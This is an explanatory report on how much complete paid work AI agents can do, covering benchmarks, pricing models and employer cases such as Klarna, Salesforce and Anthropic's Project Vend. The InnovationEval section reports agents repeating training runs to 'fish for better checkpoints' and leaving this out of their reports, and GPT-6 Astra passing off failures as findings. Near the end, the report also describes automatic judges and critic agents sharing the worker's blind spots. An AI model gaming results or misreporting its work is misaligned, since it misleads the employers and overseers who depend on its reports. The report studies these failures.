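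Progress has still been fast. The best agent in XLANG Lab's original tests in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. By early December, the highest strict score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was 44.3%, for Claude Opus 5. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test. A second run of the same model at the same setting scored only 31.4%, and Steel.dev warns that the June and August versions have different tasks and grading. It also says that reproductions by people who didn't help make the benchmark are still rare. Snorkel AI doesn't sell the leading models, but it helped with the project.

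The strict score is the better guide to whether an agent can work unsupervised, because a claim with the right amount but the wrong account code will probably be sent back. Partly finished work can still save time if a person completes it, though that person first has to find what is wrong.

In June the agents were already good at clicking and coding. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Less than 7% of their effort went into correcting mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

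XLANG Lab concluded that progress depends more on agents keeping track of a task and catching their own errors than on bigger models or longer runs. This counts against the scaling claim if scaling means only bigger models and longer runs, but not if it includes better training and scaffolds, which might supply both abilities. Codex, for instance, now has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes during long sessions and search its earlier work.

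OpenAI says businesses can use GPT-6 Astra in their existing workflows "from day one, without extensive preparation or engineering work". That may be true of a single task that someone checks. But in Snorkel AI's separate tests of work in simulated companies, the best models succeeded at the first attempt on only 25.1% of financial tasks and 30.5% of insurance underwriting tasks. An employer would need to know which tasks an agent gets right before letting it do them unsupervised.

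### Who pays when the agent fails

Suppliers charge by the seat, by usage or by the resolved case, and many combine the first two. Under seat pricing, the customer pays a monthly fee for each person who uses the agent. In September 2026 Devin's team plan cost $80 a month plus $40 for each full developer seat, according to ChangeRadar's *Windsurf · Devin*. Individual plans include a quota of work, and customers can pay for more. When an attempt fails within the quota, the supplier has used computing power and the customer loses only time. Seat pricing also works poorly for an agent that replaces people, because the supplier loses a seat each time the customer cuts a job.

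Under usage pricing, customers pay even when the agent fails or does poor work. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6% of them, so each completed task cost about $350. Simular's agent costs $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task. An accounts clerk on £30,000 a year earns about £26 in 1.6 hours, which is less than $56 at any recent exchange rate. The comparison is rough, because many of the tasks need skills a clerk doesn't have and the price of AI is falling quickly. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on another test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

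Token prices are also a poor guide to the final bill. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 launched at the same basic token price, but they use different numbers of tokens for the same work. In one set of independent tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per completed task and Fable 5.1 cost $3.76. In another firm's coding tests, GPT-6 Astra cost more, at $198 to Fable 5.1's $113. eWeek advises companies to try both on their own work and measure the cost per successful task. Cognition lets customers set a budget for each Devin Bot, which limits what they can lose on a failed project but doesn't recover the money spent.

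Salesforce charges $2 for each case its Help Agent resolves and nothing if the customer asks for a human or gives up, so Salesforce bears the computing cost of those failures. Of the three, this pricing is the closest to paying for finished work, although Salesforce also sells Agentforce per user, per conversation and per credit, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

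The weak point is the definition of "resolved". Salesforce counts a case as resolved if the customer's question doesn't need to go to a human. TIC's en la Web's *Salesforce cobra 2 dólares por ticket resuelto* (2026) raises the possibility that a generic answer closes the chat without solving the problem. If that counts as resolved, the supplier has a financial reason to make human help harder to reach, and the employer bears the consequences of the wrong answer. Suppose Help Agent closes 600 cases in a month, but 60 of those customers still have their problem. The employer pays $1,200 for all 600, and may find out about the 60 only if those customers complain.

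## What happened when employers gave agents the work of employees?

Employers have got useful work from AI agents by giving them large numbers of short, similar tasks. There is much less evidence of agents doing a whole job. In the best-documented cases, the employer brought people back, kept them for the difficult work, or needed them to direct and check the agents. Most of the figures come from companies with a reason to make agents look good. Klarna was preparing to go public, and Salesforce and the AI labs sell the agents they use.

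### Klarna's customer service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, launched a customer service assistant powered by OpenAI in early 2024. After a month, it announced that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and had held 2.3 million conversations (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that people resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's success had changed whom Klarna hired, to the disadvantage of anyone who wasn't an engineer.

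The figure of 700 workers is hard to interpret because it depends on how many chats Klarna assumed one person could manage at once. If people had handled the 2.3 million conversations one at a time, at 11 minutes each, each of the 700 would have worked about 600 hours in the month, nearly four times a full-time job. But human staff often handle several chats at once, and the 11 minutes may include time spent waiting for the customer to reply.

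The comparison of speed and satisfaction isn't quite fair either. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that many of Klarna's inquiries are simple and repetitive, while the more complicated ones go to people. An assistant that takes the easiest two-thirds of the chats will look faster than the human staff even if it is no better at any particular question.

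In February 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said AI could already do every job that people do. Fortune (2025) reported that by May he was saying the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Leggett said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. She also thought Klarna had lost staff who knew how the company worked. Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna had begun testing what he called an "Uber-type" arrangement, in which people log in and work remotely. The company hoped this would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it used through contractors.

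Klarna never withdrew the assistant, though many people were now convinced it had failed. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. That is 22% more work than Klarna had claimed in 2024. Klarna's active customers grew in number by 32% in the last year alone, which could explain the whole increase even if the assistant had not learned to handle anything harder.

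Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose by 19%, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. Revenue grew faster, by 26%, and cost per active user fell by about a tenth, though critics have used the rise in total costs against Klarna. If the assistant caused the fall in cost per user, it saved the company money, but much less than someone might expect from software that does the work of 853 people.

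Klarna (2026) reported in February that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while its revenue had doubled. The fall is weak evidence of the assistant's effect because it began more than a year before the launch, Klarna had stopped replacing most employees who left, and a few thousand of the people answering customers worked for contractors. Fortune reported the same month that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's own white-collar workforce to shrink by a third by 2030. The assistant currently handles most of Klarna's chats, but the customer service department still needs people.

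### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees keep them.

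The bank's own figure should have made it cautious. If the assistant prevented 2,000 calls a week, that was about 44 calls for each of the 45 employees, or nine a day. Unless the calls were very long, most of those employees would still have had plenty to do. The episode shows more about the bank's planning than about the limits of voice assistants, since the bank seems to have counted the calls the software answered without checking how much work was left.

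Salesforce made a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Agents were handling about half of its conversations with customers. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees to other work. The 44% cut is roughly what one would expect if agents took half of the conversations and all conversations required similar effort. But the agents probably took the easier half, so either the remaining staff became more productive or something else also reduced the need for staff. Salesforce also sells these agents, so reporting a large saving from its own use of them helps to advertise the product.

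Of the three cases, Salesforce is still the strongest evidence that agents can reduce employment now. It could cut thousands of jobs without an agent that could do one support worker's whole job. Leaders who say agents will replace workers and critics who say agents can't do a job may both be right about a support department like Salesforce's.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

Customer service agents deal with one inquiry at a time. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claude something closer to a whole job, running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a mini-fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. Claude had to decide what to stock, find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and avoid running out of money.

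Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, gave the job of shopkeeper to Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month in early 2025 and named the agent Claudius. Claudius could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at running a business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Employees discovered that it would stock tungsten cubes, which are small, heavy and expensive, and talked it into selling them at a loss. It also spent a day insisting that it was a person who could deliver goods while wearing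 a blue blazer.

Of Claudius's failures, its handling of discounts is the most useful for judging whether an agent can hold a job. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although almost all of its customers worked at Anthropic. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again. A new shop assistant could easily make the first mistake, but most would remember the correction.

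Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought better instructions and tools could fix many of the problems. *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a second phase that tested this. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, took over the shop. The engineers added customer records, a stock system that showed what each item had cost, and better web browsing. They also made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it gave a customer a quote. Its quotes had higher prices and longer waits but were more realistic, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. The shop also opened branches in New York and London.

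Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent with the title of chief executive, but this helped much less. The manager approved requests for generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It was the same kind of model as Claudius and had the same tendency to please, so it was poorly placed to correct Claudius. This matters for employers who plan to use one agent to check another, because two agents built on similar models may make the same mistake.

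Although the shop made a profit, The Decoder notes that Claudius remained open to manipulation and made legal errors. It was ready to fix a price for onions months in advance until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered a security guard $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. When The Wall Street Journal ran a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red. The reporters were trying hard to break it, but real shops have dishonest customers too.

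By April 2026 Anthropic had moved on to an experiment with a marketplace. Project Vend is a small test with one shop at a time, and Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the rules together, so nobody can say exactly how much the better model contributed. Anthropic gave a lot of the credit to making Claudius follow procedures. That fits the broad reading of the scaling claim, in which some of the improvement comes from ordinary engineering, and counts against the idea that a bigger model alone would have fixed the shop's problems.

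### The AI labs as their own customers

AI labs should get more from agents than anyone else. They have the newest models, their employees know how to use them, and much of their work is programming, which agents do best. If agents could already replace most employees in any office, they could probably do so at the labs.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices itself, but an outside employer might, and would need to gain a great deal from each worker to justify the expense.

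The figure of 3.1 measures running time, not output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it comes to 24.8 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, including agents that run at the same time and "subagents" that other agents start. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug and uses only one answer, the time of all four counts, as does an afternoon that an agent spends on a wrong approach. Anthropic's figure of six agent hours per employee hour has the same weakness, so it doesn't show that Anthropic gets twice as much work from its agents as OpenAI does.

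OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, which is better evidence than how long the agents ran. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, a researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which could easily include some of the hardest to check.

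Agents seem to have taken over some work that people used to do for one another. Several OpenAI teams held regular office hours to help researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could improve other systems. Posts to one of the main technical help channels also fell. These declines are more convincing evidence than a count of agent hours, because researchers who were getting bad answers from agents would presumably have gone back to asking colleagues. But high-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

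Google's figures show a similar division of labour. By April 2026, AI was generating 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Agents and developers together completed one complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Yet the news site Decrypt reported that in October about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both percentages can be true because an engineer may have to correct an agent's understanding of the problem even when the agent writes all the code.

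Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave much of the credit for better models and a faster schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released in five weeks, to AI's help in building its successors. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he did not claim the process could run on its own. The safety report is the more useful source on this point because it assessed the whole process, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a successful run of products. AI's help may also have become more important after the report's measurements were taken.

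### Why faster coding hasn't produced much more software

Two large studies suggest that ordinary software companies have the same trouble as the labs. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events at 718 companies, including changes to code, project records and calendar entries. The companies adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the economists could compare changes at companies that had adopted them with changes at companies that had not yet. Both coding assistants and coding agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment.

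Code review was the obstacle with agents. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. An agent can produce a proposed change in minutes, but someone who didn't write it has to understand it. That moves work from junior programmers, who write much of the routine code, to the senior ones who approve it. It also helps explain why a company can get far more code from its agents and still be unable to let many engineers go.

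*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI had a large effect on how much code people wrote and a much smaller one on how much software they released. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

They summarise the problem using the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI is useless without extra people, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At a high value, an employer can freely swap one for the other. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low.

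A textbook formula shows how much this matters. Suppose human effort *H* and AI effort *A* both start at 1 and count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is:

Y = (½H⁻³ + ½A⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the company doubles its AI effort and keeps the same people, output rises by 21%. If it multiplies its AI effort by ten, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited AI would add hardly anything more. The equal weights are invented, so the exact percentages don't describe any real company. But output would still have a limit with other weights, because people still have to do their part of the work.

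Supporters of scaling can reasonably reply that the estimate describes agents that write code for people to review, and that a better agent might need less review or do the reviewing itself. That would raise the elasticity and therefore the ceiling. Still, the study shows why cheaper or more numerous agents of the present kind won't be enough. Agents would have to become good at the steps that people still do.

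### Layoffs "due to AI" and the employment figures

A company can truthfully blame AI for a layoff even if no agent does the work of the people who left. It may be cutting payroll to pay for data centres, or cutting jobs now because it expects agents to be ready next year. Managers may have hired too many people during the pandemic and would rather tell investors about AI than about that mistake. Leggett wondered whether Klarna's claims of savings were related to its plans to sell shares.

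Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the American software company IgniteTech, replaced nearly 80% of its staff from 2023 onwards because many of them resisted using AI. Their replacements were other people who were keener on it. To show that an agent had taken a job, an employer would have to say what the employee used to do, who or what does each part now, and whether the work is still as good. Commonwealth Bank's employees could refute its claim because they could see how many calls were coming in, but outsiders can rarely check such claims.

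National employment data avoid the problem of companies' motives, though they can't show what any particular agent does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The economists allowed for shocks that hit a whole company at once, but hiring in technology also slowed when interest rates rose in 2022, and it is difficult to separate that slowdown completely from any effect of AI.

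In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1%. The two studies' results may conflict less than they seem to. An employer that stops recruiting juniors harms people who never get a job there, while the pay and hours of its existing staff hardly change. Both studies cover a period when most people were using chatbots, before agents could do hours of work at a time, so they are better evidence about who is likely to lose out first than about how many jobs the agents of late 2026 can do.

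## How much complete paid work can agents do today?

In July 2026, the best agent in the most realistic test of freelance work completed about one project in six well enough for a paying client to accept. The best agent in October 2025 had managed one in forty. Tests like this avoid some of the problems with employers' claims, because researchers give an agent a whole assignment and judge what it delivers. But results can differ widely between tests. In one test from 2025, graders usually preferred GPT-5's software development to a human professional's, while graders in another accepted fewer than 2% of its projects.

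### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a collection of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, published it in October 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They kept a project only if it came with the client's brief, all the input files and the professional's finished work.

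The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent gets a project's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare its version with a professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. To pass, the agent's version must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's, and a "reasonable client" would have to accept it as the work they had ordered. The judges agree 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

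Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, lists of what each finished project should contain. These often didn't work, especially for design, because an agent could satisfy the items and still produce something no professional would hand over.

A human freelancer probably wouldn't score 100% either. The professionals chose which samples to sell, presumably ones they were pleased with, and a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse. In other ways the test is easier than real freelancing, because the briefs are complete and no client changes their mind halfway through. The index also leaves out work done directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, so it doesn't cover the jobs that Klarna and Salesforce gave to agents.

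### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus was the best agent at launch, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Scale AI calculated that Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer. That is about $287 per completed project, less than half the average price, so it mostly completed the cheaper ones. Early successes included producing sound effects, logos, advertisements and written reports, and separating a singer's voice from a recording.

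In 45.6% of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and Scale Labs describes some of it as "child-like". In 35.7%, something was missing, such as the end of a video. Other failures included corrupt files and drawings of a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

The rate hardly moved for several months. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Cowork, reached 4.17%, or ten of 240 projects. That was four more than before, a difference that could easily be luck. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Early reports such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* used an initial figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

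The test setup had changed as well as the models. At the launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project and worked through either typed commands or a simulated screen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous setup. Each model ran in its own company's coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, with the added ability to see and use a screen. It had a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip when needed. The budget rose to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

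The researchers also added a "worker-critic loop" because agents tend to overrate their own work. One agent does the work, and a second reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing them with the brief. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The researchers found that the loop improved the results and let agents turn a larger budget into better work.

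The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore combines better models with better scaffolds and more computing power per project, the mixture that the broad reading of the scaling claim relies on. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Its budget was three times as large, but its prices were higher, so it got less than three times as much computation. Anthropic may also have changed the training and not only the size of the model, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

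At a success rate of 15.8%, hiring an agent isn't yet a bargain for the client. If every attempt had used its full $150 budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The true cost was lower, because the researchers chose budgets that most attempts would not use up. But the client would also have to look through about six deliverables for each acceptable one, without the professional's version that the judges had for comparison.

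No result newer than July's appears to be public. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current rate is probably higher than 15.8%. Outsiders can do little to check the index because they can see only ten of its projects. The developers keep the other 230 private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI publishes a series of reviews that grade benchmarks as verified or flawed. Its review of this one, *Remote Labor Index*, marks it "Not enough info" instead.

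### Why an automatic judge overrated the work

Employing people to examine 3D models and watch videos is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge, an agent that opened the human and AI versions in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its pass mark until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, the same share that people had accepted. When they tried it on newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%.

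A bathroom renovation shows what went wrong. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model without surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice the mismatch. Operating professional software is among agents' weakest skills, so the automatic judge had much the same weakness as the agent.

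Older models' work was often visibly bad, so a judge could reject it without looking closely. Newer models' mistakes are harder to notice. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was far better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work, including the ring and the bathroom, and wouldn't have accepted any of them as finished.

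The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking which model is ahead. But an employer who relied on it would have thought GPT-5.5 was almost three times as good as it was.

The critic in a worker-critic loop probably has the same blind spots as the worker. It can still help, because noticing that a video stops after 20 seconds is much easier than judging whether the animation is good enough to sell. But a person still needs to decide whether the work is ready, because the critic's approval isn't enough, just as the approval of Claudius's manager wasn't enough in Anthropic's shop.

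### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, where Mechanize's founders used to work, has tested agents on its own employees' tasks. In February, its senior researcher Anson Ho informally tried to hand over parts of his job. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. In a larger test that followed, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no help from a person.

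Epoch's staff graded the work against the rubric they would use for a colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a second round in November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

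The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to work out what mattered. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 plenty of examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer with the same assignment made a simple one. In the November round, models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful about letting them grade their own work.

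GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

That mistake helps explain why a score of 65% doesn't mean that an agent can do 65% of the job. The output limit might be only one of many requirements on a rubric, but getting it wrong spoiled the main conclusion. Someone would have had to notice the problem, rerun the experiment and rewrite the findings. The requirements an agent meets may also be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments.

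An agent can have a very high average score even when most of its work is unfit to use. Suppose a report has 20 requirements, and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score will be 95%, but only 36% of its reports (0.95²⁰) will meet all 20. Someone has to find the faults in the rest, without knowing in advance which reports contain them. An employer may accept a minor fault, such as a badly placed label, but can stop checking only when serious faults are rare, and the average score doesn't measure how rare they are.

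Epoch removed a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. The finding that no model met the employee standard on any task is slightly less damning for agents because the test left out a task that an agent could do.

The chart also illustrates how automation might spread through an office like Epoch's. Nobody lost a job when an agent became good enough to make basic charts, and a designer still does the difficult ones. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as agents reach the required standard on more tasks.

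### Agents' Last Exam

Epoch's test depends on the standards of one small institute. Agents' Last Exam covers far more occupations, and a program can check most of the results by fixed rules. AI CERTs reported first scores of about 24% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Claude Fable 5, with every agent scoring zero on the hardest group of tasks. GPT-5.5's lead is odd, given that Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index.

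Later models have done better. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks agents on 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with 45.9% of the tasks passed, and GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth, with 42.6%. They are only four tasks apart and ran in different harnesses, so their order means little.

OpenAI reports a higher figure for GPT-6 Astra, 59.3%. Snorkel AI's results for the model are a pass rate of 42.6% and an average score of 73.1%, which presumably includes credit for partly finished tasks. OpenAI may have used different tasks, different scoring or more favourable settings. Until someone explains the difference, it would be a mistake to treat the gap between 24% and 59.3% as a year's progress. Comparing 24% with 45.9% is safer, though the test has changed since the first scores.

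### GDPval

Agents look much better on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy, nearly all done mainly on a computer. In one task, the model acts as a police department's firearms training coordinator and writes a report for the chief about buying new rifles. Experts in the occupation compare the result with a human professional's and say which is better.

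GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 already beat people at some kinds of work, including software development, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. OpenAI found that performance more than doubled from GPT-4o (spring 2024) to GPT-5 (summer 2025). Its economist Ronnie Chatterji still described AI's value as "a complement to workers" in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

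GPT-5 completed only four of the 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index, or 1.67%. Both results can be right, because a model that could write half the reports in an office might complete hardly any of the projects in a design studio. The rifle report is a single document, and language models are best at writing. An architecture project might need a floor plan, a 3D model and a set of pictures that all show the same room.

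More recent GDPval results are harder to interpret because they rate models against each other. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a player gains points by beating others. Claude Fable 5 led with 1,932 points in June 2026, according to Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026). On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means graders would prefer one model's work about ten times as often as the other's, but the preferred work may still be unusable to any employer. On the Remote Labor Index, newer models' Elo ratings rose steadily even though clients would still have rejected nearly all of their work.

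### Research without a set answer

Some of the most valuable work has no finished version to copy. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a new way of training AI models. Epoch chose a method from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, to find a technique that beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

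Owen and Bye (2026) reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human researchers. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and after the same amount of training time it had achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying methods it already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

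Both agents' reports made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the agents repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An employer who trusted either report would have paid for a discovery that didn't exist.

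Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to come up with the idea, but they still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 abandoned the method after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that coming up with an idea and carrying it out well are both obstacles.

This is a hard test. The researchers picked a method that had worked well enough to publish, and plenty of human researchers with the same chips and the same goal would also have failed to equal it. The test also involves only one invention. Agents have done much better on better-defined research. On a test of writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, Fable wrote one that was 18.71 times as fast as an optimised starting point, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. An agent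 can measure a kernel's speed after each change and tell whether the change helped. OpenAI's "research intern" also works on well-defined tasks, so its success is compatible with the failures on InnovationEval.

### Why the tests disagree

The headline figures count different things, and only some of them are percentages of finished work.

| Test | What the agent does | Who or what grades it | What the figure counts | Best recent figure |
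|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects with complete briefs | Three people | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own work | A research institute's tasks, with a new employee's background information | Staff, by hand | Requirements met | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2), with no task up to an employee's standard |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional assignments with checkable results | Mostly a program | Tasks passed | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
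| GDPval-AA | Tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations | A comparison of two models' work | Rating relative to other models | 1,932 points (Claude Fable 5) |
| InnovationEval | One open-ended research project | Researchers, who also check for inflated results | Share of a human method's improvement | 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Task length does not seem to explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Its projects took people more than twice as long as those in earlier comparable tests, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on the longer projects than on the shorter ones. A "time horizon", the length of task that an agent can usually complete, therefore describes these results badly, although it works well for coding. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish some digital art in minutes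 that would take a person hours. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, the agents tested in June failed all of the longest tasks. Task length seems to matter more when the tasks are otherwise alike.

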